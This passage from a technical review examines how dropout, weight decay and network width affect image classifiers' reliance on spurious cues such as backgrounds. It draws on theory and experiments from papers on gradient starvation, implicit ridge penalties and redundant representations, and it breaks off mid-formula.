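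Helmbold and Long also construct data on which dropout concentrates reliance instead of spreading it. One feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. On every example, exactly *n*/2 of the other *n* − 1 features agree with the label, so their majority vote is always correct by a margin of one. With a very weak L2 penalty (λ at most 1/(30*n*)), the model learns this majority vote and makes no errors. With 50% dropout and an even *n* above 125, it puts too much weight on the single feature and gets at least 10% of examples wrong.

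Dropout makes the model concentrate its weight on the single feature, probably because a close vote among many weak features becomes unreliable when half of them are randomly removed. If the single feature is the background of an image and the weak features are faint details of a bird, dropout has increased the model's reliance on the background.

### Dropping whole routes

The same pressure can act on whole routes through a network. In *FractalNet*, Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2016) built networks from parallel columns of different depths, with joins that average the columns' outputs. They trained these networks with drop-path. Half of the time, each join dropped each input with a probability of 15% but always kept at least one. The other half of the time, the network used only one column from input to output.

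Each route therefore has to predict the label by itself. Without drop-path, one route could make an initial prediction and another could correct it. For example, one route might predict the label from the background while another memorised the exceptions. Drop-path could in principle discourage that solution.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, drop-path and dropout together reduced a 20-layer network's error from 35.3% to 28.2% when training used no image augmentation. The deepest column alone had an error of 29.05%, nearly as low as the full network's. But every column receives the whole image, and accuracy alone does not show whether the columns use different cues or the same one.

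### Gradient starvation

By contrast, ordinary classifier training often steers a network towards using only the strongest cue. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. Its push on each example is proportional to how far the model's probability for the right label falls below 100%. The push is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, but falls to 0.01 once an easy cue has raised the probability to 99%. A harder cue in the same example then gets a fiftieth of the original push and may never be learned.

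"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" shows, using some approximations, that in a linearised network trained with an L2 penalty, strengthening the stronger of two linked features weakens the network's response to the other. The paper also describes an experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two crescents of points. When a small gap allowed a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position, and neither weight decay nor dropout changed this. This is direct evidence against assuming that either method always spreads reliance across cues.

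Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on squared outputs. A network can reduce the loss on a difficult example by relying more on a cue it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old cue also enlarges the outputs on examples the network already gets right. The new penalty increases with those outputs, which favours learning another cue.

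One test of spectral decoupling used images of coloured digits. The colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. Deliberate errors in the labels limited a perfect shape classifier to 75% accuracy. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%.

The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. Both networks scored 9.4% on images that kept the colour but not the digit, so both were using colour. The standard network's predictions from colour were so confident that shape could not outweigh them, while those of the network trained with spectral decoupling were less confident.

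On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points. These results depended on careful tuning, and the tuning for the coloured digits used the test environment. The additional cue happened to be the intended one, but if a network learned the core feature first, the same mechanism would encourage it to add a spurious one.

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, got weaker results on a sequence of tasks in which a small coloured square indicated the label. Dropout before the last layer did not help at rates of 25%, 50% or 75%. Spectral decoupling helped when every training image contained the square, but not when 75% or fewer did. Even where it helped, average accuracy stayed below 70%, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without the squares.

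### Spreading on purpose

Some researchers want networks to learn redundant features because these may help when conditions change. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) consider several features that each predict the label perfectly. Gradient descent can reach zero loss using only one of them, which leaves no training signal for using the rest. The model then fails on new data where that feature is missing. They call a feature "weakly relevant" if it adds nothing when all the other features are available but helps when only certain subsets of them are. Dropout creates such subsets at random, and a very high dropout rate makes them small.

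They tested this on networks already trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned, or trained further, these networks on four image collections, each with four parts that differ in style or setting, such as sketches and photographs. They trained each network on three parts and tested it on the fourth. During fine-tuning, they switched off 90% of the units in the layer before the output, which corresponds to λ = 9 in the linear calculation.

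| Fine-tuning method, ResNet-50 | Average accuracy on the unseen part |
|---|---|
| No dropout | 72.0% |
| Best ensemble (combining several versions of the network) | 72.9% |
| 50% dropout | 73.3% |
| 90% dropout | 74.0% |
| 95% dropout | 73.5% |

A vision transformer, a larger network of another type, gained less, rising from 70.5% to 71.4%. When the earlier training had used simpler image augmentation, 90% dropout added only 0.6 points to the ResNet-50's accuracy, compared with 2.0 points in the main experiment. For a network trained from scratch on one of the collections, the best dropout rate was about zero.

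Zhang and Bottou conclude that very large dropout helps a network use features it already has but hinders it from creating new ones. They argue that fine-tuning is nearly linear, which would explain why the linear derivation is a fair guide here. The accuracy gains fit this account but do not show which features the networks added.

Whether extra cues help depends on how conditions change. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout training gives performance guarantees on new data in which the inputs are multiplied by random factors, including zero, which removes an input. A background that points to the wrong class is a different problem, because the cue is reversed rather than lost. If two identical cues share the weight equally, losing one halves the output, but reversing one reduces the output to zero. Neither change to the spurious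 cue would affect a model that used only the core cue.

### What changes in deep networks

In a deep network, an L2 penalty applies to the weights in each layer and not to the overall strength of a route. Suppose a cue passes through two weights in succession, *a* and *b*, so that its strength is their product. The smallest penalty for strength *s* is *a*² + *b*² = 2*s*, reached when both weights equal √*s*. One route of strength 1 then has a penalty of 2, and two separate routes of strength ½ have the same total, so splitting the signal no longer reduces the penalty. With three weights per route, splitting the signal equally between two routes increases the penalty by 26%.

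Weight decay still favours sharing if the two cues meet early in the network. When both feed the same hidden unit, dividing the weight between them lowers the penalty from 2 to about 1.41. Weight decay can therefore favour spreading or concentration, depending on where the cues' paths join, so the two-input result does not carry over automatically.

Zhang and Bottou likewise note that L2 regularisation, dropout and combining models trained on different subsets of features all encourage a linear model to use more features, but that these methods are no longer equivalent in a multilayer network. There, an L2 penalty on the inner layers encourages sparse representations. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that weights and features aligned only at the strongest of the four weight-decay settings tested. The paper interprets this as a bias towards low-rank weights, which pass on only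 a few independent combinations of their inputs. One such combination could still include signals from both the bird and the background.

Dropout also stops acting like a simple penalty on weights. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, show that its effective penalty can depend on the labels and can even be negative. In their example, a small network outputs 0 when the label is 8, so its squared error is 64. When half of its nodes drop out at random, it sometimes outputs 4 or 8, and the average error falls to 54.

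They also study data in which every input equals the label, which is either 0 or 1, so the inputs are identical cues. If there are more than 18 inputs and the hidden layers are wide enough, every network that minimises the dropout loss has at least one negative weight. Their proof uses a network in which each hidden unit responds to one input only if all the earlier ones are missing. Removing any single input leaves this network's output unchanged, so a test that removed cues one at a time would show no reliance on any of them, although the network can fall back on every one.

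Helmbold and Long present the negative weights as a counterpoint to the common view that dropout prevents co-adaptation, where units work only in combination with particular other units. *Dropout* (2020), a later theoretical paper, argues that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. Other researchers have found that dropout can remove features from a network.

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives equations for how a two-layer network learns to imitate another network from noisy labels. When two hidden units learned the same signal, dropout made their errors less alike, so the errors partly cancelled in the output. The network performed better even though each unit matched the signal less closely. With as many units as signals and a small learning rate, strong dropout prevented the units from specialising, and each stayed equally aligned with every signal.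 Dropout here spreads signals across units without adding new signals. The model's inputs are independent, so it contains no correlated spurious cue that dropout could lead the network to use.

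## How overparametrisation can act as a hidden penalty on the weights

In one simple kind of network, spare capacity has the same effect as regularisation. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide network whose inner layer keeps its random starting weights predicts almost exactly what a linear model with an L2 penalty would, even when the network itself is trained without one. This implicit penalty makes the model rely on the spurious feature. Their theory covers standard training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found that model size did harm only under reweighted training.

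### What the covariance measures

C, introduced earlier, is the covariance between an example's label and the model's output after a swap of its core feature. In the linear version of the theory, each input consists of *d* core numbers *x* and *d* spurious numbers *y*. The label *g* is a weighted sum of the core numbers, with weights θ*, plus random noise. After the swap, the new core numbers have nothing to do with the original label, so only the model's spurious weights *w*_y contribute:

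C = *w*_yᵀ Σ_yx θ*

Here Σ_yx contains the covariances between the spurious and core inputs, so C is zero when these are uncorrelated.

C also limits how well the model can do when core and spurious features no longer go together. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on randomly paired features is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

When C = 0.6, that is 0.4, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The bound holds because the labels of the original and swapped inputs are unrelated, so no output can correlate strongly with both.

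The measure works best when the two features occupy separate inputs. Colour and digit overlap in Color-MNIST, and Bombari and Mondelli note that even a model with exactly the right weights can have a nonzero C when features overlap.

### How a penalty creates reliance and then hides it

Suppose there is no penalty and there are at least as many examples as inputs, so that the data determine every weight. Least squares then gives

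*ŵ* = θ* + (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀε,

where each row of *Z* is a training input, ε is the label noise, and θ* now includes a zero for every spurious input. The noise is as likely to push the spurious weights up as down, so C is zero on average. It can differ from zero in a single training run, but when examples far outnumber inputs, its size is at most of order log *d*/√*d*.

A ridge penalty changes this, for the reason that the two-input calculation in the previous section illustrated. For many inputs with a normal distribution and a limited number of examples *n*, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to

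θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τ*I*)⁻¹ *P*_y Σ θ*.

Σ is the covariance matrix of all 2*d* inputs, *I* is the identity matrix, and *P*_y sets the core entries to zero. The number τ is the penalty λ adjusted for the limited data. It solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/*n*) tr[(Σ + τ*I*)⁻¹Σ],

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With unlimited data, τ equals λ and the formula reproduces the two-input result.

In their synthetic data, *d* is 400, *n* is 2,000 and the label noise has a variance of 0.25. Only one core input affects the label. It has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.87 with a spurious input whose variance is 2. For these settings the formula simplifies to

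C = 1.5τ / (τ² + 3τ + 0.5).

The table gives the resulting values, along with the test loss from a companion formula. The test data follow the same pattern as the training data, and the loss excludes the label noise that no model could predict.

| Penalty λ | C | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

C peaks at a penalty of about 0.57 and then falls, as it did in the two-input example. At λ = 10, C is low mainly because the model no longer predicts much, and its test loss is more than five times the minimum.

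### Correlated and simple features

The size of C also depends on the data, including how much the spurious feature still varies once the core feature is known. In Color-MNIST, if we code the digit and the colour each as +1 or −1 and their correlation is α, this leftover variance is 1 − α². The smaller it is, the more a penalty shifts weight to the colour. In the synthetic data, raising the leftover variance from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers C from 0.33 to 0.22 at λ = 1.

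The other factor is the simplicity of the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the feature varies most. This eigenvalue is large for a plain blue background because its pixels change together. If 100 background pixels each have variance 1 and always change together, a model can read their shared value by giving each pixel a weight of 0.01. The squares of these weights sum to 0.01, whereas reading a single core pixel with the same variance takes a squared weight of 1. The tenfold rescaling in the previous section gave the spurious cue the same advantage.

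Their bound on C captures both factors. Apart from a term that depends on the core feature and the labels, C cannot exceed

τ × (largest variance of *y* − smallest leftover variance) / smallest leftover variance,

where "largest" and "smallest" refer to directions in the space of spurious inputs.

In the synthetic data, raising the largest eigenvalue from 2 to 15 increases C from 0.33 to 0.82 at λ = 1. This change makes the spurious feature more informative as well as simpler, so it does not isolate the effect of simplicity. The leftover variance stays at 0.5 while the total variance grows, which raises the correlation between the spurious input and the core input from 0.87 to 0.98.

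Their test on photographs has a similar weakness. They took the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures of boats and trucks and treated the middle 22-by-22 square of each as the core feature and the border as the spurious one. They measured C by shuffling the middles across the borders. Adding random noise to the borders made them less uniform, and C fell for both linear regression and random features. Their measure of simplicity is the largest eigenvalue divided by the total variance, so it does not depend on the overall strength of the border. But the noise also hid information about whether the picture contained a boat. The division into middle and border is also crude, since any part of a boat that extends past the square counts as spurious.

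### Why the best penalty for test loss leaves some reliance

Engineers usually choose λ by testing on held-out data that resemble the training data. In the synthetic example, they would choose a penalty of about 0.1, where C is 0.23 and still rising.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty λ that minimises test loss lies where C is positive and increasing. A penalty reduces the error from fitting label noise, and for small λ this reduction is proportional to λ. The penalty also pulls the weights away from their true values, but the error this adds is at first proportional to λ², so a small enough penalty always lowers the test loss. C also starts to increase as soon as λ rises above zero. If there are enough examples, the test loss reaches its minimum before C reaches its peak.

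The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and core inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also sets an upper limit on 2*d*/*n*, the ratio of inputs to examples. For the synthetic data this limit is about 0.0035, which would require roughly 230,000 examples. The pattern still appeared in the experiment with only 2,000, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

With 230,000 examples, however, the same formulas give a best penalty so small that C would be only about 0.001. The theorem guarantees that some reliance remains at the best penalty, and that it is still growing there, but puts no lower limit on its size. The trade-off matters most when examples are scarce relative to inputs. The paper mentions two datasets with plenty of examples: MNIST, with 60,000 images and about 2,000 inputs, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and about 3,000 inputs. Their ratios of inputs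 to images are about 0.03 and 0.06, still well above the limit for the synthetic data.

Some reliance on a blue background can lower the test loss, because the background is evidence for a boat as long as most boats in the test data are on water. The reliance becomes harmful when that pattern breaks, as in Bombari and Mondelli's example of a network that mistakes a person swimming in the ocean for a boat. When they tested their models on randomly paired features, the error closely followed C, and changes in the data that raised one also raised the other.

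### The effective penalty of a very wide model

The wide network in their main theorem is a random-features model, like the one Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. It has *p* random features, each the result of applying a curved function, the activation, to a random weighted sum of the inputs. When *p* is far larger than *n*, the model's predictions on new inputs come close to those of linear regression with the penalty

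λ̃ = (2*d*/*n*) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2*d*/(μ₁²*p*)) · λ.

For normally distributed inputs, the constant μ₁² measures the strength of the activation's linear part, and μ̃² measures the strength of the rest of the activation. The first term contains neither λ nor *p*, so it remains as the model gets wider. The second term comes from the explicit penalty λ and vanishes with increasing width.

A rough calculation, simpler than the paper's proof, shows where the first term comes from. Each random feature is the sum of a straight-line part and a curved part. With very many features, the curved parts of any two training examples are almost unrelated, so each example gets its own direction in the space of weights, much as it did from the noise features in the theorem on memorisation. The model can use that direction to fit the error *r*ᵢ that the straight-line part leaves on example *i*, with almost no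 effect on its predictions for new inputs.

Both parts add to the sum of squared weights. Fitting the error on example *i* adds about *r*ᵢ²/(*p*μ̃²), and using linear weights *w* adds about 2*d*‖*w*‖²/(*p*μ₁²), where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squares of *w*. Without an explicit penalty, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest total, so it minimises

Σᵢ *r*ᵢ²/(*p*μ̃²) + 2*d*‖*w*‖²/(*p*μ₁²).

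Multiplying this by *p*μ̃²/*n* does not change which solution is best, and gives

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ² + (2*d*/*n*)(μ̃²/μ₁²)‖*w*‖².

This is ridge regression, with the first term of λ̃ as its penalty. The width *p* has cancelled out. The model fits every training example exactly, but on new examples it behaves like a penalised linear model that doesn't fit the training examples exactly.

With *d* = 400 and *n* = 2,000, 2*d*/*n* is 0.4. Bombari and Mondelli put the ratio μ̃²/μ₁² at about 0.1 for tanh, a common S-shaped activation, and about 0.01 for a nearly straight activation made of a line plus a small cubic term. Multiplying each ratio by 0.4 gives hidden penalties of about 0.04 and 0.004 (the paper rounds them to 0.05 and 0.005).

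In the synthetic example, raising the penalty from 0.004 to 0.04 increases C from 0.02 to about 0.14. It also lowers the test loss from 0.17 to 0.13, so someone looking only at test loss would see an improvement. In the experiment, with 20,000 random features and no explicit penalty, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly straight activation, which agrees with the theory.

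Both models had the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone cannot explain the difference. If the activation were exactly linear, the hidden penalty would be zero at any width, because the model would have no curvature to memorise with. The penalty also depends on the amount of data, and would be a tenth as large with ten times as many examples and the same inputs.

### Experiments with a trained network

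Bombari and Mondelli also looked for the effect in networks that learn their own features. In their two-digit Color-MNIST, 1 − α² was 0.25, so about 93% of the zeros were blue and about 93% of the ones were red. Linear regression behaved much as it had on the synthetic data. C was near zero at small penalties, rose until λ was around 10, and then fell. When they made the colour less predictive, C fell at every penalty, but the ordinary test loss rose because the colour had been useful.

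They then trained a two-layer network with 300 hidden units on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks. At high penalties it resembled the linear model, but at low penalties it differed, with C remaining substantial even when the explicit penalty was almost zero. The same happened on a version of Color-MNIST with all ten digits, in which odd digits were mostly red and even digits mostly blue. In another experiment, they distorted the images of boats and trucks with either a change in brightness or a blur like frosted glass, and the type of distortion correlated strongly with the class. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, C then rose slightly as the penalty increased from a low level, before falling as usual.

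A hidden penalty would explain why C stays high without an explicit one, but the theorem does not cover these networks because their inner weights change during training. They also use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, while the theorem requires an activation that is symmetric about the origin, such as tanh.

Incomplete training might also explain the result. The networks trained for 1,000 epochs in batches of 1,000 images, at a learning rate of 0.003, which gives only 1,000 updates on a Color-MNIST set of 1,000 images. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so some of the remaining reliance may come from stopping before the weights had settled. Training the same networks for longer, or with activation functions closer to linear, would help to separate the two explanations.

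### Intermediate widths and learned features

The theorem describes a limit in which *p* grows faster than *n*(log *n*)^4, so it does not cover models with about as many features as examples, or fewer. Even for wide models, the proven error bound shrinks very slowly. One of its terms is (log *d*)^1.5/*d*^(1/8), which is about 7 when *d* is 400, before it is multiplied by an unknown constant. The evidence that the formula works at ordinary sizes therefore comes from the experiments.

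A different hidden penalty appears at smaller widths. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) shows that, when the explicit penalty is above zero, a random-features model with a finite number of features behaves, on average over the random draws, like the infinitely wide model with a larger penalty. Widening the model reduces this added penalty, while the part of the hidden penalty that Bombari and Mondelli describe remains. Their theorem therefore does not imply that each additional unit makes a network rely more on the background.

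The equivalence with linear regression also means these wide models can learn only linear relationships. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) shows something similar when the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions all grow in proportion, in that the model learns the linear part of the target and the nonlinear part acts like random noise. Suppose recognising a bird's shape requires combining pixels in a nonlinear way, but a weighted sum of pixels is enough to detect a blue background. A random-features model in this regime would then use the background because it could not learn the shape, whatever the penalty. A network that trains its inner layer might learn both.

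Theory for such networks is at an early stage. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network with one core feature and one spurious feature, using inputs that take only two values. It assumes that every training step uses fresh examples, so its analysis does not cover the hidden penalty, which arises from fitting a fixed training set. Nobody has yet proved that the penalty still arises when a network learns its own features from a fixed training set.

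## The view that extra width and dropout make copies, not new signals

Spare capacity can add signals to a network only if the network uses it to encode something new, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. In several image classifiers, neurons added beyond a certain width mostly repeat what the other neurons already encode. Dropout tends to make a network encode fewer signals, each in more places. On this view, neither overparametrisation nor dropout explains why a bird classifier learns signals from the background.

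### Cutting a layer into random chunks

The main evidence on width comes from Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They trained image classifiers of increasing width and studied the last hidden layer, whose activations feed directly into the output. They kept a random "chunk" of this layer's neurons in a wide network, set the other neurons' activations to zero, and measured the test error without retraining. They did this for 500 random chunks of each size.

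Small chunks did badly, as expected of a network missing most of its last layer. But above a critical size, a chunk did about as well as a complete network of that width trained separately. Its excess error, meaning how much worse it did than a combination of 20 of the widest networks, fell in proportion to 1/√*w*, where *w* is the number of neurons in the chunk, so quadrupling the chunk's size halved the excess error.

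Averaging repeated measurements of a single quantity reduces the uncertainty at the same rate, which suggested that neurons in a wide layer act like repeated measurements. On this account, each neuron added to a narrow network helps it learn new features of the data. Beyond the critical width, added neurons copy features the layer already contains, each with its own random noise, and the output averages over the copies. Doimo and colleagues call a chunk large enough to stand in for the whole layer a clone.

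The 1/√*w* rate would be weak evidence by itself, because averaging independent noise lowers squared error in proportion to 1/*w*, and classification error need not fall at either rate. But the clones passed two other tests. They still classified almost every training image correctly, and a linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from a clone's. The small errors that remained were nearly uncorrelated, as independent noise would be.

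| Training data | Neurons in last hidden layer | Neurons needed for a clone | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The last column gives the number of coordinates needed to describe how the activations vary. Doimo (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* that the classification task determines this number and that widening the layer hardly changes it. If so, the added neurons must encode the same information as the old ones.

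However, both the reconstruction score and the dimension could miss a small extra signal. The reconstruction score weights each neuron by how much its activation varies, so a chunk could score 0.99 without containing a signal responsible for 1% of the variation. A signal with only two values, such as red or blue, can split the data into two clusters without adding a dimension to either cluster.

The copies depend on the width of the whole network. When Doimo widened only the last layer of a narrow network, the test error stayed about the same. Copies still appeared when Doimo widened the earlier layers and kept the last layer at 128 neurons, and about 16 neurons were enough for a copy.

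### When copies appear

According to the thesis, wide networks produce clones only if they are regularised and fit the training data exactly. When Doimo removed weight decay from two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, the excess error of their chunks no longer fell as 1/√*w*, and the reconstruction errors stayed correlated throughout training.

The timing of training points to the second condition. One CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, but its chunks could not yet fit the training images on their own. Over roughly the next 20 epochs, the training error of the larger chunks also fell to zero. The network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9% after it had fitted the training set, so the late copying may have helped.

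Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with up to 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer, four times the standard number. Even the widest network did not fit its data exactly, getting about 8% of its training images wrong, and it showed none of the signs of cloning. A chunk of 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the full layer. Doimo and colleagues conclude that 8,192 neurons are too few to encode all of ImageNet's relevant features redundantly. By their account, then, neurons added to a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet still learn new features.

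Other researchers blame the same two conditions, exact fitting and regularisation, for extra signals. The large models of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training example but did badly on exceptions to the spurious correlation, and an L2 penalty makes a linear model put some of its weight on a spurious cue. In the thesis, these conditions produce redundancy. It describes wide networks as learning "redundant representations instead of overfitting to spurious correlation".

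The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because "spurious correlation" in that sentence evidently means a chance pattern in a training sample, which disappears in new data. The background in Waterbirds is instead a systematic pattern that would help on any new photographs collected in the same way. None of the cloning experiments separated core features from spurious ones.

### How much of the extra width is redundant

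Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, found independent support for the view that extra width makes copies. They varied the width of several image networks from a quarter to four times the standard size. They counted redundant units, whose activations are nearly a linear combination of other units' activations, and prunable units, whose removal has little effect on the output. In most networks, at least one of these types more than doubled in number each time the width doubled.

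Explicit regularisation mattered much less here. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, each doubling of width multiplied the number of redundant units by between 2.17 and 2.39, whether training used weight decay, dropout, image augmentation, all three or none. The criterion for redundancy is looser than the one for clones because it allows 5% of the variation to go unexplained. This may be why weight decay looked necessary in the study of clones but not in this one. The number of non-redundant units also grew, though more slowly than the network, so wider networks did encode some things that narrower ones did not.

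*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) complicates the ImageNet result. In its experiment, a linear probe classified CIFAR-10 pictures using a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe trained on the full layer. Unlike the chunk experiments, this one fitted new output weights, and CIFAR-10 has far fewer classes than ImageNet.

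The number of neurons needed depended heavily on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the probe needed 10% of the neurons for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100 and 80% for a collection of flower photographs. The layer apparently repeats some information many times and other information hardly at all. Discarding neurons also lowered accuracy much more on a few classes than on the rest. Average accuracy with a random subset of neurons could therefore make the layer look full of copies even if it also holds signals that matter only for a few images.

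*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) challenges the copying view more directly. It visualises the inputs that activate a network's entire hidden state, and the pictures suggest that wide networks encode more information than narrow ones trained to the same test accuracy. If so, widening a network can add information to a layer even after accuracy has levelled off. The visualisations are not conclusive, though, and they don't show whether the network uses the extra information.

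### What dropout removes

People usually expect dropout to add signals because its penalty on a linear model falls when several agreeing cues share the weight. In a network with a limited number of neurons, however, storing one signal in several places leaves less room for others.

Networks can encode more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the patterns overlap, so the features interfere with one another slightly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer encodes in this way. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the total activity,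 the number of effective features is

*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four features with equal shares of the activity give *F* = 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. A layer is in superposition when *F* exceeds its number of neurons.

They applied this measure to small networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons, trained on three tasks, each to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost features more sharply than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, so the network has to give up its less essential features, and a wide network gives up fewer because it has more room.

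They describe this analysis as preliminary. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so dropout probably removed some that the tasks needed. The measure also gives little weight to weak features, as the 97% example shows, so a weak spurious signal could remain without much affecting the count.

Toy autoencoders, which compress a list of features into a few neurons and then try to reconstruct it, show a similar effect. With 50% dropout, a feature that depends on one neuron is undisturbed half the time, while one spread over four neurons is undisturbed only 6% of the time. Sharing neurons among many features therefore works less well, and in small experiments dropout mostly reduced superposition. When features occurred often and differed in importance, however, dropout encouraged weak representations of the less important ones.

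Something similar happens in larger networks. In *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, Prince, Fajardo and colleagues (2024) trained ten AlexNets on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Higher rates concentrated the variation in a layer's activity in fewer directions, although accuracy stayed within a ten-point range. Networks trained with about 70% dropout best withstood the removal of neurons, and higher rates made them more fragile. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) found that dropout makes the input weights of hidden neurons line up along a few directions, which makes the network less complex.

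Dropout does not always increase redundancy, however. Nanda and colleagues expected it to, and trained ResNet-50s with dropout rates from 10% to 80% to check. Changing the rate hardly affected the share of neurons that a probe could do without. They suggest that a wide enough layer becomes redundant whatever the dropout rate.

The clearest evidence that dropout can remove an unneeded signal comes from very small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained these networks on two tasks with two binary inputs. In the COPY task, the answer is the first input and the second is irrelevant. In the XOR task, the answer depends on whether the inputs differ, so the network needs both.

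They separated the information that neurons carry into redundant information, which several neurons each provide; unique information, which only one provides; and synergistic information, which neurons provide only in combination. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 50%, the networks lost redundant and synergistic information about the inputs in the COPY task but preserved it in XOR. They attribute the drop in COPY to the loss of the irrelevant input. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose in both tasks. Dropout thus removed information the task did not need and led the networks to store the rest in more neurons.

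This result concerns attributes unrelated to the label, like the irrelevant input in COPY. It does not show what dropout would do with a second input that matched the first 95% of the time. Such an input could serve as a backup whenever dropout disturbed the neurons carrying the first one, and the linear penalty favours sharing in that situation.

Dropout also discouraged memorisation in an early study, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with either true or random labels, at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. With random labels, higher dropout rates slowed training and led to worse solutions.

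Dropout did not prevent memorisation, though. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could protect memorised information by copying it to other neurons, but that training would not encourage more copies than the dropout rate required. They tested this by removing more and more neurons from the trained networks. Training accuracy barely fell until the share removed passed the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on true labels lost much less. This is consistent with the networks having made just enough copies, although the researchers did not count them directly.

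### What the copies contain

Networks copy features that help to predict the labels, including spurious ones. The copying view would rule out extra signals only if training restricted copying to core features, and nothing in training does this. In the CIFAR-10 cloning experiments, the networks may well have copied features of the water as well as features of the boats.

A simple model shows what copying would do to such a network. Suppose each copy scores an image by adding 0.5 if the bird indicates the right class, then adding 1 if the background also does or subtracting 1 if the background indicates the wrong class. Each copy also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a positive total gives the right answer. Before noise, ordinary images score 1.5 and exceptions score −0.5. Averaging 16 copies with independent noise leaves these scores unchanged but cuts the standard deviation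 of the noise to 0.25. If 5% of images are exceptions, the error rates are as follows:

| Images | One copy | Average of 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7% | almost 0% |
| Exceptions | 69% | 98% |
| All | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The wider network has learned nothing new and weighs bird and background exactly as before. Its average error has halved, but its error on the exceptions has risen to nearly 100% because noise no longer leads it to classify some of them correctly by chance. Sagawa and colleagues also saw average error fall and worst-group error rise as their reweighted models grew. Copying cannot explain why reweighting helped their small models, but it shows that worst-group error can rise without a larger network relying more on the background.

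Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked how networks learn core and spurious features. In one experiment, the core feature was whether an even or odd number of ten input values were negative, and the spurious feature was the same property of four other values. The two agreed in 90% of the training examples. A network with 100 hidden neurons developed a separate group for each feature. After the network had learned the core feature, the group for the spurious feature still responded to it, and a retrained last layer could still extract it.

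A random chunk of such a layer would contain neurons from both groups. It could pass every test for a clone, and each clone would carry the spurious feature.

The spurious feature persisted even when Qiu and colleagues added regularisation. Their analysis of the loss helps to explain why. If the core feature contributes γ_c to the output and the spurious feature contributes γ_s, and the two agree in a share λ of examples, the average loss is

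−λ ln φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) ln φ(γ_c − γ_s),

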